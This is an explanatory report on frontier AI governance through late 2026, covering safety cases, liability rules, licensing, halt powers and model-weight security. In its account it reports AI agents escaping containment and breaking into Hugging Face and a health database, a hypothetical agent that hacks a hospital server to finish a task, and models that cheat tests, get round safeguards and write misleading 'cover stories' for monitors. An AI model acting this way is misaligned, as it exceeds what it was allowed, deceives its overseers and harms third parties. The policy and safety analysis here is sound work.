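A requirement to prove safety gets harder to meet as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. If a regulator licensed only systems with a convincing safety case, it could in effect ban these more dangerous systems until somebody finds out how. The scientists who want the requirement would probably accept that, but many of their critics wouldn't.

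### A worked example

A safety case needs test results and an argument that explains why they are good enough, and under what conditions. A developer that has only followed its own safety framework therefore hasn't made a safety case, because it must also justify the framework's thresholds.

Suppose a company wants to release a model that could help people with basic training to make a biological weapon. A very simplified case for this one danger might look like this:

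| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Public access to the model adds no more than 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people |
| Hazard | Someone with basic training gets past the safeguards and obtains complete instructions |
| Mitigations | Filters on questions and answers; staff who review suspicious accounts |
| Evidence | 300 skilled testers each spent a week trying to get complete instructions, and all failed; expert estimates of how many people would try, and how many would succeed |
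| Argument | Multiply the number of people who try by the share who get past the safeguards, then by the share of those who carry out an attack because of the model |
| Limits on validity | Six months, this version of the model, and no access to its weights |

The company's experts estimate that 100 people a year would try, and that 1 in 1,000 of those who got complete instructions would carry out an attack that they couldn't have managed otherwise. Even if 300 attempts have all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, by a statistical rule of thumb. The yearly risk could therefore be as high as 100 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit.

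So the case fails, even though no tester beat the filters. The company could commission 3,000 week-long attempts, which would take roughly 60 person-years, or it could offer the model only to verified customers and argue that fewer attackers would have access. Two of the three numbers are also expert guesses that testing the filters can't improve. Laying out the argument shows how much depends on those guesses, though it doesn't make them reliable.

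Buhl and colleagues use a far stricter limit in their illustrative sketch, a chance of less than 1 in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They don't claim the sketch would be sufficient for a real system.

### Pumps, aircraft and AI models

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on adapting them to AI. In engineering, a safety case covers a system from the start of development until it goes out of service. Other industries adopted the method after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that companies could follow every design rule without thinking hard about whether the whole system was safe.

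Bengio and colleagues cite aviation, medical devices and defence software. In European air traffic management, an organisation that wants to change a system has to argue first that the change is safe enough. Britain's Ministry of Defence expects a safety case for its equipment, including software, and expects its project teams to keep the case up to date. The medical example is the infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient at a controlled rate. The US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps between 2005 and 2009. Its 2014 guidance asks manufacturers to include a safety case when they apply to sell a new one.

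AI developers have nothing like those 56,000 reports. Pump makers know from experience that nurses mistype doses and batteries fail, but the worst AI disasters have never happened. AI systems also lack parts with known failure rates, which engineers use to justify claims about very rare events. Aviation engineers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. They can't test an aircraft for that long, but they can estimate a system's failure rate from those of its parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is about 1 in 10 billion.

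This calculation doesn't carry over well to AI safeguards. Suppose a filter and a monitoring system each miss 1 attack in 1,000. If their failures are independent, only 1 attack in a million gets past both. But if both are language models with similar training, an attack that gets past one may usually get past the other, and the combined failure rate could stay close to 1 in 1,000.

An infusion pump also does one job, and its maker decides when to change it. A general-purpose model can be put to an open-ended range of uses, its customers connect it to new tools, and its developer replaces it within months. If the model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, its developer may be working to add them.

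### The cases developers have published

Most of the early work on AI safety cases came from researchers outside the companies. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument: the model can't cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it wouldn't cause one even if it could, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The British government's AI Security Institute took up the method the same year. It has worked with outside researchers to publish a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, and outlines of safety cases based on outside controls and on training models to debate each other.

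No developer is known to have published a full safety case, meaning one that covers every serious hazard of a frontier model and states how much risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind came close for one hazard in 2025. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because this would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an understanding of its own situation. In DeepMind's tests, the model did not have enough of either.

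In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for setting out its structure unusually clearly. But they found important gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to release the model. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

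They also disputed the central premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, a faulty software update caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, an ordinary change went through a privileged channel and the usual checks failed, without anyone hiding anything. These are good counterexamples, although an AI system that deliberately caused such damage more than once would probably need some stealth to avoid being shut down.

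Barrett and colleagues thought the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. They considered the gaps typical of the field rather than a particular failing of DeepMind.

Anthropic has published several documents that resemble safety cases. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models' own actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. A commentary on LessWrong, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, called this the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. DeepMind's case came out earlier, but Anthropic's covered models the company had already released and came with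 reviews by METR and an internal team.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more elaborate. Its misalignment section has eight numbered claims, several with subclaims, followed by a list of limitations and a review by Claude itself. One claim is that Anthropic is "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model in nearly all situations. Another is that if such misalignment exists, the company's safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends much more on the absence of hidden misalignment than on Anthropic's ability to contain it. The format helps readers see this, but words like "unlikely" leave them to guess how much risk remains.

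METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March and agreed that the risk was very low, but found several subclaims weak without further analysis. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A safety case matters most before release, when a company doesn't yet have such evidence.

### When the developer wants a particular answer

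A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model will want its safety case to succeed, and the people who write the case work for the developer, so they can be biased without meaning to be. The best-known warning comes from one of the industries the scientists cite. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because those involved assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was "safe anyway".

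One remedy is for reviewers to start by assuming that the system is unsafe. Barrett's team tried to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe to deploy by writing three "counter-cases" against the main parts of DeepMind's argument. They also recommend that reviewers work out how a system could cause harm before reading the developer's analysis, so that the analysis doesn't limit what they look for. Their first round took about four person-months for a single hazard. Developers could put in much more effort than that, but the work would have to start well before the planned release date.

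Reviewers also need to be independent of the developer. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. This is better than leaving the choice to managers, but a regulator would be more independent of the company than the trust is. METR went further in an early 2026 pilot with four developers by writing the risk assessment itself.

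Outside review is less useful if the developer can change the claim it has to prove. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be a better measure of the danger, but a reviewer who only checks whether the evidence supports the company's claim would miss the effect of the change. This is why the scientists wanted governments to set the limits.

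They also wanted developers to be liable if their safety claims turn out to be false. This would make exaggeration costly but also encourage company lawyers to make the claims vaguer and leave out hazards that a court could later say the company had foreseen. For the penalty to work, a regulator would have to reject vague cases.

### Three liability rules and one hospital

The liability demand covers harms that "can be reasonably foreseen and prevented", including foreseeable harms from deploying powerful but unpredictable systems. This is stricter than the ordinary negligence standard developers might want courts to apply, but it isn't quite strict liability.

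Suppose a company sells an AI agent for office work. A customer tells the agent to finish a payroll job by evening. The agent can't open a file it needs, so it breaks into a hospital's server and knocks the hospital's records offline. A patient dies, and the hospital loses $50 million. The developer had tested the agent for months without seeing it break into anything, but knew it couldn't predict how the agent would behave under pressure.

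Under ordinary negligence, the hospital and the patient's family have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose better containment would have cost $2 million. Counting only the hospital's $50 million loss, a 1% chance of such an accident gives an expected loss of $500,000, so the developer wasn't careless. A 10% chance gives $5 million, so it was. The claimants have to prove their case, but the result depends on a probability that nobody knew.

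Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was, and claimants only have to show that its agent caused the harm. Courts already apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives. The rule gives a company a reason to consider whether to release a product, as well as how carefully to build it. Critics say it would also discourage useful products and make developers pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

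Under the scientists' rule, the developer couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody had predicted this particular break-in, because it knew the powerful system it released was unpredictable, and damage of this general kind was foreseeable. The claimants would still have to show that the developer could have prevented the harm. Not releasing the agent would always have prevented it, so the rule would be very close to strict liability if courts counted that as prevention, and closer to negligence if they counted only precautions that leave a usable product. The 2024 paper doesn't specify which interpretation applies.

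### Europe withdraws one law and extends another

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have helped people like the patient's family. It would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and formally withdrew it that October. It saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. National governments had shown little interest, and a European Parliament committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary.

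Some opponents of the withdrawn directive thought that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive already covered enough. The revised directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, now explicitly including software and AI systems. It also gives claimants some of the help with evidence that the withdrawn directive would have provided. For example, if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law, and the rules cover products that reach the market after that date. In the first days of December 2026, the revised directive's grade on the five-grade scale was therefore "enacted but not yet in force".

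In the hospital example, the patient's family could sue under these rules but the hospital couldn't, because only individuals can claim. The family would still have to prove that the agent was defective, using the presumption if necessary. The developer could argue that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless the country had removed that defence. The scientists wanted developers held responsible for unpredictable systems, but this defence could let some avoid liability.

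### The lawsuits of 2026

American developers face suits under existing state law, while bills on AI liability are pending in Congress. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed separately, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. All but Arizona's attorney general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June.

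Much of the states' case is about harm to ChatGPT's users, such as from dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. But the states also accuse OpenAI of creating "cyberhacking agents" that broke into other companies, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). In its complaint, Idaho alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The states say these harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children, and that its review of misaligned models has found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face.

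The word "foreseeable" makes these suits similar to what the scientists asked for, but the states are using consumer protection laws, which mainly punish companies for deceiving or mistreating customers. A company that openly warned of catastrophe and sold the product anyway would be harder to hold liable under those laws. The states may also settle. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle similar claims about social media. A settlement like that could make ChatGPT safer for teenagers without any court deciding who is responsible for what an autonomous agent does.

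Two other suits raise that question more directly. On 29 September, a public-interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). If the group can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to call the attack unforeseeable. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

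On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the July escape, and that companies have since been investigating thousands of similar events, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. The non-profits want a court order. Under the California law they rely on, a judge could tell developers to contain their agents better, but private claimants can't collect damages. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company that runs ChatGPT, so the case may also test how far responsibility extends beyond the business that builds the models.

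### Damages larger than the company

Even a clear rule on who pays would give developers too little reason to prevent the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Adding its September liquidity of $146.6 billion gives about $228 billion. At $13 million per death, roughly the value that American regulators put on preventing one, this would cover about 17,500 deaths. Buhl and colleagues count tens of thousands of deaths as a catastrophe, so the money could run out at the low end of their range. Selling the rest of the company after such an event would raise far less than $1.5 trillion.

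This also weakens a company's incentive to prevent harm. A 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage has an expected cost to society of $100 billion, but a company worth $1.5 trillion can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $15 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk. In a large enough catastrophe, there might be no functioning court to hear the claims.

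Compulsory insurance is a partial answer. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund, but the total is only about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to deal with any damage beyond that. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, proposes making developers pay punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A developer would then pay for part of the uninsurable risk before a catastrophe, while it still has money. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a suitable test, but a court could award punitive damages only in a suit that allowed them, and the non-profits' case in San Francisco does not.

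## Should governments license frontier AI and be able to halt it?

Courts award damages only after the harm, which is too late if a catastrophe costs more than the developer could pay. A licence requires a company to get the government's approval before it begins a dangerous activity. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be prepared to take five steps with "exceptionally capable future AI systems": license their development, restrict their autonomy in key social roles, halt their development and release, control who gets access, and require security that could keep out state-level hackers. Restricting autonomy might mean, for example, letting an AI system recommend cutting power to part of a city but requiring a person to give the order.

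The scientists want governments to apply these measures only to exceptionally capable systems, such as an autonomous one that could circumvent human control, and only "until adequate protections are ready". Governments need to be able to impose them before such a system appears, because a legislature that waits until then would probably finish drafting the law too late.

### What would need a licence

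Legislators would have to decide which activities need a licence. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the work into assembling the chips, training the model and releasing it. In its example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer that model to customers. A single licence with conditions at each stage could serve the same purpose.

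A company's own use of a model could also need permission. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is cautious about new regulation but thinks it looks fairly practical to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether the model had passed.

The law also has to define which systems it covers. A developer can estimate the computing power of a training run before it starts, but not what the model will be able to do. A licence to train therefore needs a threshold based mainly on computing power, while a licence to use or release a model can depend on test results. For example, the law could require a permit for any training run above 10^26 operations, and a second permit to use or release the model only if tests showed that it came close to a red-line capability.

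To get the licence, a developer would have to show that its model is hard to steal, that outsiders have tested it, and that someone will monitor it for problems after release. Smith considers three options for the US regulator. The Department of Commerce already runs export controls and the government's AI testing, the Department of Energy has supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets, and a new agency could concentrate on AI alone. He thinks speed may be the regulator's most important quality. The regulator would need the power to suspend a licence as soon as new evidence appears, with an appeal afterwards.

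### A comparison with medicines

People who propose AI licences often compare them with drug approval, where companies already need permission to test and sell a drug, and regulators can halt testing or sales.

| Step | Medicines in the United States | A possible frontier AI licence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the risky part of development | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to block the first trial in people | The developer submits a risk assessment and a security plan before a large training run |
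| During development | The FDA can stop a trial that endangers volunteers | The regulator can stop training or internal use if tests reveal a dangerous ability |
| Before sale | The maker submits its trial results for review | The developer submits a safety case and outside test results |
| After a change | The maker needs new approval for important changes | The developer reports updates and reapplies after a large one |
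| Withdrawal | The government can suspend approval at once if a drug is an imminent hazard | The regulator can order the developer to switch the model off, but can't recall downloaded copies |

AI may change too quickly for FDA-style review. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that the FDA's median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, though the FDA may have saved some of the time by accepting weaker evidence. An AI developer may replace a model before a ten-month review ends. METR needed eleven weeks to study how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and a licensing decision would involve several questions as hard as that one.

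Updates make this worse, because even a small change to a model can alter its behaviour. The FDA has begun to approve plans for limited future changes to AI medical devices along with the devices themselves, so makers don't have to reapply each time. A frontier AI regulator could do the same for routine fixes, but it would still have to decide how much extra training turns an approved model into a new one.

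Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that regulators would struggle to define the product and would face uncertainty too deep to express as probabilities. A drug trial compares patients who took a known dose with patients who didn't, but no trial can establish how often a model will try to escape its developer's control in circumstances nobody has thought of.

### Why ask permission first

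The most detailed early argument for licences is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. Its co-authors include Gillian Hadfield, who also co-wrote both of the scientists' papers, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argues that fines punish a company only after it has broken a rule, so if one violation could cause large-scale harm, a government has good reason to check beforehand, as it does with airlines, power stations and banks.

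They think licensing only the release of a model may be inadequate. Somebody could steal or leak the model before its release, and some models may never go on sale because the developer uses them to invent other things. They cite two kinds of research that already need permission. The builder of an experimental aircraft in the United States must get a special certificate before testing it. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, assess their security and accept inspections.

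Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the most dangerous activities, and only where other rules look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. They also warned that premature rules could lock in poor standards and burden safety research, so they wanted governments to invest first in tests and expert staff. *Certified Safe* (2024) also supports approval before release, but lists steps that governments should pursue before applying it to frontier models. These supporters of licensing are therefore asking governments to prepare, which is roughly what the scientists asked for.

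### Enforcement

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that people with bad intentions would train models without a licence. Governments could catch them by monitoring data centres, but this gets harder as training gets cheaper. Their example is Falcon, one of the most capable open models of mid-2023, which its developers trained on 384 chips for 60 days. That is about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $800,000 at Amazon's lowest price of $1.44 per chip-hour.

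The scientists report that AI chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training methods 2.5 times more efficient, so the cost of a given level of ability would fall by a factor of 3.5 a year (1.4 × 2.5). At that rate, a developer could match a model that costs $1 billion today for $1 million in about five and a half years, since 3.5^5.5 is roughly 1,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most. But the scientists want the measures only until protections are ready, and a few years might be enough to build some of them. The newest frontier model will also still need a supercomputer that is hard to hide. The objection is much stronger for older abilities, because once hundreds of groups can afford to train a model that helps people make biological weapons, licensing won't stop all of them and society will need other defences.

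### Licences for the wrong thing

Guha and colleagues worry that licences would target the wrong danger. Car safety officials can design crash tests because they know how people crash cars, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes it. This is a serious problem for a licence that certifies a model as safe in general. It is less of a problem if the regulator tests only for a few named dangers, because an official can find out whether a model helps someone make a pathogen without knowing how well it gives tax advice.

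Guha and colleagues also doubt that language models add much to the danger from biological weapons. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used chatbots for an hour and got the names of four possible pandemic pathogens and advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues found much the same information by browsing Wikipedia, and suggested that governments might do better to control laboratories and raw materials. Their doubt was reasonable at the time, but by May 2025 Anthropic's weapons-planning trial had found that Claude Opus 4 helped people far more than the internet alone. Controls on materials are still a good idea, but they do nothing about an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

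Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of the same research, favours incident reports and outside audits with government oversight. A government could learn a lot this way without hiring a large expert staff. The scientists want both too, but they differ from the paper on what should happen when an audit finds something alarming, because an official who can only read the report can't stop the company from going ahead.

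### Incumbents and open models

Licences can also protect the companies that already have them. Guha and colleagues cite a study of 63 new medicines that put the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion, and they fear that similar burdens would leave AI to a few large companies. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that with such concentration, a single flaw in a model could expose thousands of apps that run on it, and an applicant may be rejected everywhere if employers all use the same hiring tool.

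Training a frontier model already costs so much that a licence would exclude few additional competitors. Anthropic spent almost eight times the cost of that median medicine on computing and infrastructure alone in the first half of 2026. The danger to competition is greater if lawmakers leave the threshold unchanged while better methods bring more and more small developers above it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations, and waiting periods before a regulator's staff can take jobs in the industry.

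The objections that licences are unenforceable and that they would crush competition also conflict to some degree, since a rule that everyone ignores can't protect incumbents. Both can be true only if honest small developers obey the law while criminals and foreign states don't. That is possible, but the government would then know about most of the serious developers, which is much more than critics suggest.

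Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, goes further and questions the motives of companies that want regulation. He told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He had some grounds for suspicion, since Sam Altman had asked Congress that May for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings, a Washington think tank.

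OpenAI was less supportive of the idea when it faced something similar. In June 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration, it initially released its GPT-5.6 models only to customers the government had vetted. It said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). The episode suggests that incumbents can't count on licensing to favour them, though it doesn't show what OpenAI wanted in 2023. In any case, most of the scientists who made the demand don't work for AI companies, so Ng's suspicion doesn't rebut their argument.

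Openly released models are the hardest case for licensing. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a regulator who later discovers a danger cannot recall it. A cautious regulator would therefore refuse open release for any model near a red line. That would make it harder for outside researchers to find faults that a company might miss or hide. The scientists' exemption for small, predictable models would protect most open-source work, and vetted researchers could study the strongest models on a company's own machines. But no licensing law, however well drafted, would satisfy people who want frontier models to be open.

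### How to stop a model

Governments can halt an internal model only if they know about it, and they learn of one only from the company, its auditors or a worried employee. In response to the 2026 cases in which AI agents escaped containment, LawAI, a legal research organisation, called for mandatory incident reports, more information about the AI that companies use internally, and clearly defined powers for government to respond.

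The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would create one such power. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Like the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, it is not yet binding. The scientists also wanted a power that could be used earlier, to halt a system because of "worrying capabilities", which could mean before it has done anything.

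The US government has already stopped a release without any such law. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including access by the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed the order concerned a jailbreak of Fable 5. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

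Officials can therefore quickly take a model off the market if it runs on the developer's own servers. But this order rested on export controls, which govern foreigners' access to American technology. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the order stopped American staff from using the models or training new ones. A general permit system would need authority under existing law or a new act of Congress, and courts would quickly block one that had neither, according to the legal journal Just Security.

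A power to halt AI models is open to abuse if its rules aren't published. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a president could secretly favour companies that support him, or demand changes to what a model tells its users. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but the danger would exist under any president. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complaining of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants the restrictions to be temporary, public and open to challenge in court.

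Stopping a training run is technically easy, since the developer can save the run's progress and resume later. If a halt left 100,000 chips idle at $2 an hour each, the company would lose $4.8 million a day, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent daily on research and development in early 2026. A halt on automated AI research would be harder to define. Lorica asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. A ban on new training runs above a computing threshold is much easier to write and check, but it would leave companies free to improve their methods on smaller runs.

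Ordering a developer to turn off a server wouldn't stop a model that has already escaped. Cloud companies would have to find and delete its copies, possibly in several countries at once, and some owners of infected machines wouldn't know they had a copy. Governments would need to rehearse this with cloud companies before an emergency.

#### Foreign competitors

RANE thinks the release limits of June 2026 threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell rival models. A short halt need not have that effect. A country whose companies are six months ahead can stop them for up to six months before rivals catch up, provided nobody steals their work in the meantime. A longer halt would need an agreement with other countries and a way to check that they obey it, most plausibly by monitoring large collections of chips. China already requires developers to get approval before they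 launch a generative AI service to the public, but this is very different from stopping a training run.

### Keeping state hackers out

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of years of research and can remove the safeguards. A licence or an order to halt then restricts only the original developer, so the scientists wanted protection against state-level hackers as well as ordinary criminals.

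Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set the usual security standard in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security, the highest of which should defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They concluded that no AI company could reach that level at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

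One simple precaution is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. A thief could copy them in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about three months at one megabit per second, which would give the security team a good chance of noticing. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include limits of this kind. The limits would do little against an employee who walks out with a disk, and in 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must protect against.

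No outside assessor appears to have published evidence that any frontier developer meets RAND's highest security level. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect against the most capable states, but doesn't promise to do so itself. The study of promises to the White House found little public evidence of how most companies protect their weights. Russian state hackers broke into the email of senior Microsoft executives in late 2023 and went unnoticed for weeks, so even a company with a very large security staff can fail against this kind of attacker.

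Attackers are also improving. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by employees of AI companies, Dawn Song, who now works at Meta, says AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software. The attacker may also be the model itself, as when an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face during a security test. A developer therefore has to contain its own models as well as keep spies out.

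### Do such systems exist yet?

The best evidence that the scientists' condition has been met is an Axios report of 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They say both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely.

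The report describes two main technical problems. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating, sometimes by getting round safeguards. Second, developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the sources say the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people who check it. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

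The sources are anonymous and Mills published no test results, so an outsider can't tell how often the models got out of control or how hard the testers made it to do so. Some of the sources may also want to influence a dispute with their managers. But other evidence supports their account. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which Mills attributes to an unreleased model. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The models are also clearly very capable, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

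Whether this meets the condition depends on what "circumvent human control" means. If it means getting past restrictions set by the developer, at least one system has done it. If it means resisting a determined effort to shut the system down, nobody has published evidence of that, and the models Mills describes do not yet surpass people in virtually every field. The scientists wrote of systems that "could" circumvent control, which favours the first reading. A government that accepts only the second reading would be waiting for the event that licences are supposed to prevent.

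OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. Staff at both companies have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would stop outsiders from misusing them, but it wouldn't prevent another escape like the one that hit Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If a law licensed only public release, a company that kept its most dangerous models internal would not need a licence for them.

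Four months earlier, in *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,171 signatories in one count and later more than 1,300. They include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and two co-authors of the 2024 paper, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan. The signatories say the effort is needed because no company or country wants to slow down alone while others compete.

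The letter asks for less than the scientists did. It doesn't mention licences, and it asks for the option to buy time without saying when anyone should use it. But its signatories include people who run research at the leading companies, and they say the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow frontier AI development. Two years earlier, the scientists had asked governments to start building that capacity.

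## How far has the US federal government gone?

Most frontier developers are American, so the US federal government is best placed to create the powers Bengio and colleagues wanted. It has mostly relied on voluntary measures. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI, and the one general duty a president had placed on developers had lasted about a year. The exception to this voluntary approach came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market for more than two weeks.

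| Date | Step | Adoption status |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden orders developers to report on their largest models | Law in force from early 2024 to 20 January 2025; nothing since |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump's Executive Order 14409 sets up a review of new models | Voluntary for developers |
| 12–30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Law in force, for one company |
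| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request | Voluntary |
| 3 August 2026 | The White House confirms that its testing framework is finished | Voluntary, and unpublished |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign a safety accord with Trump | Voluntary pledge |
| 3 December 2026 | The same companies set deadlines for the accord | Voluntary pledge |
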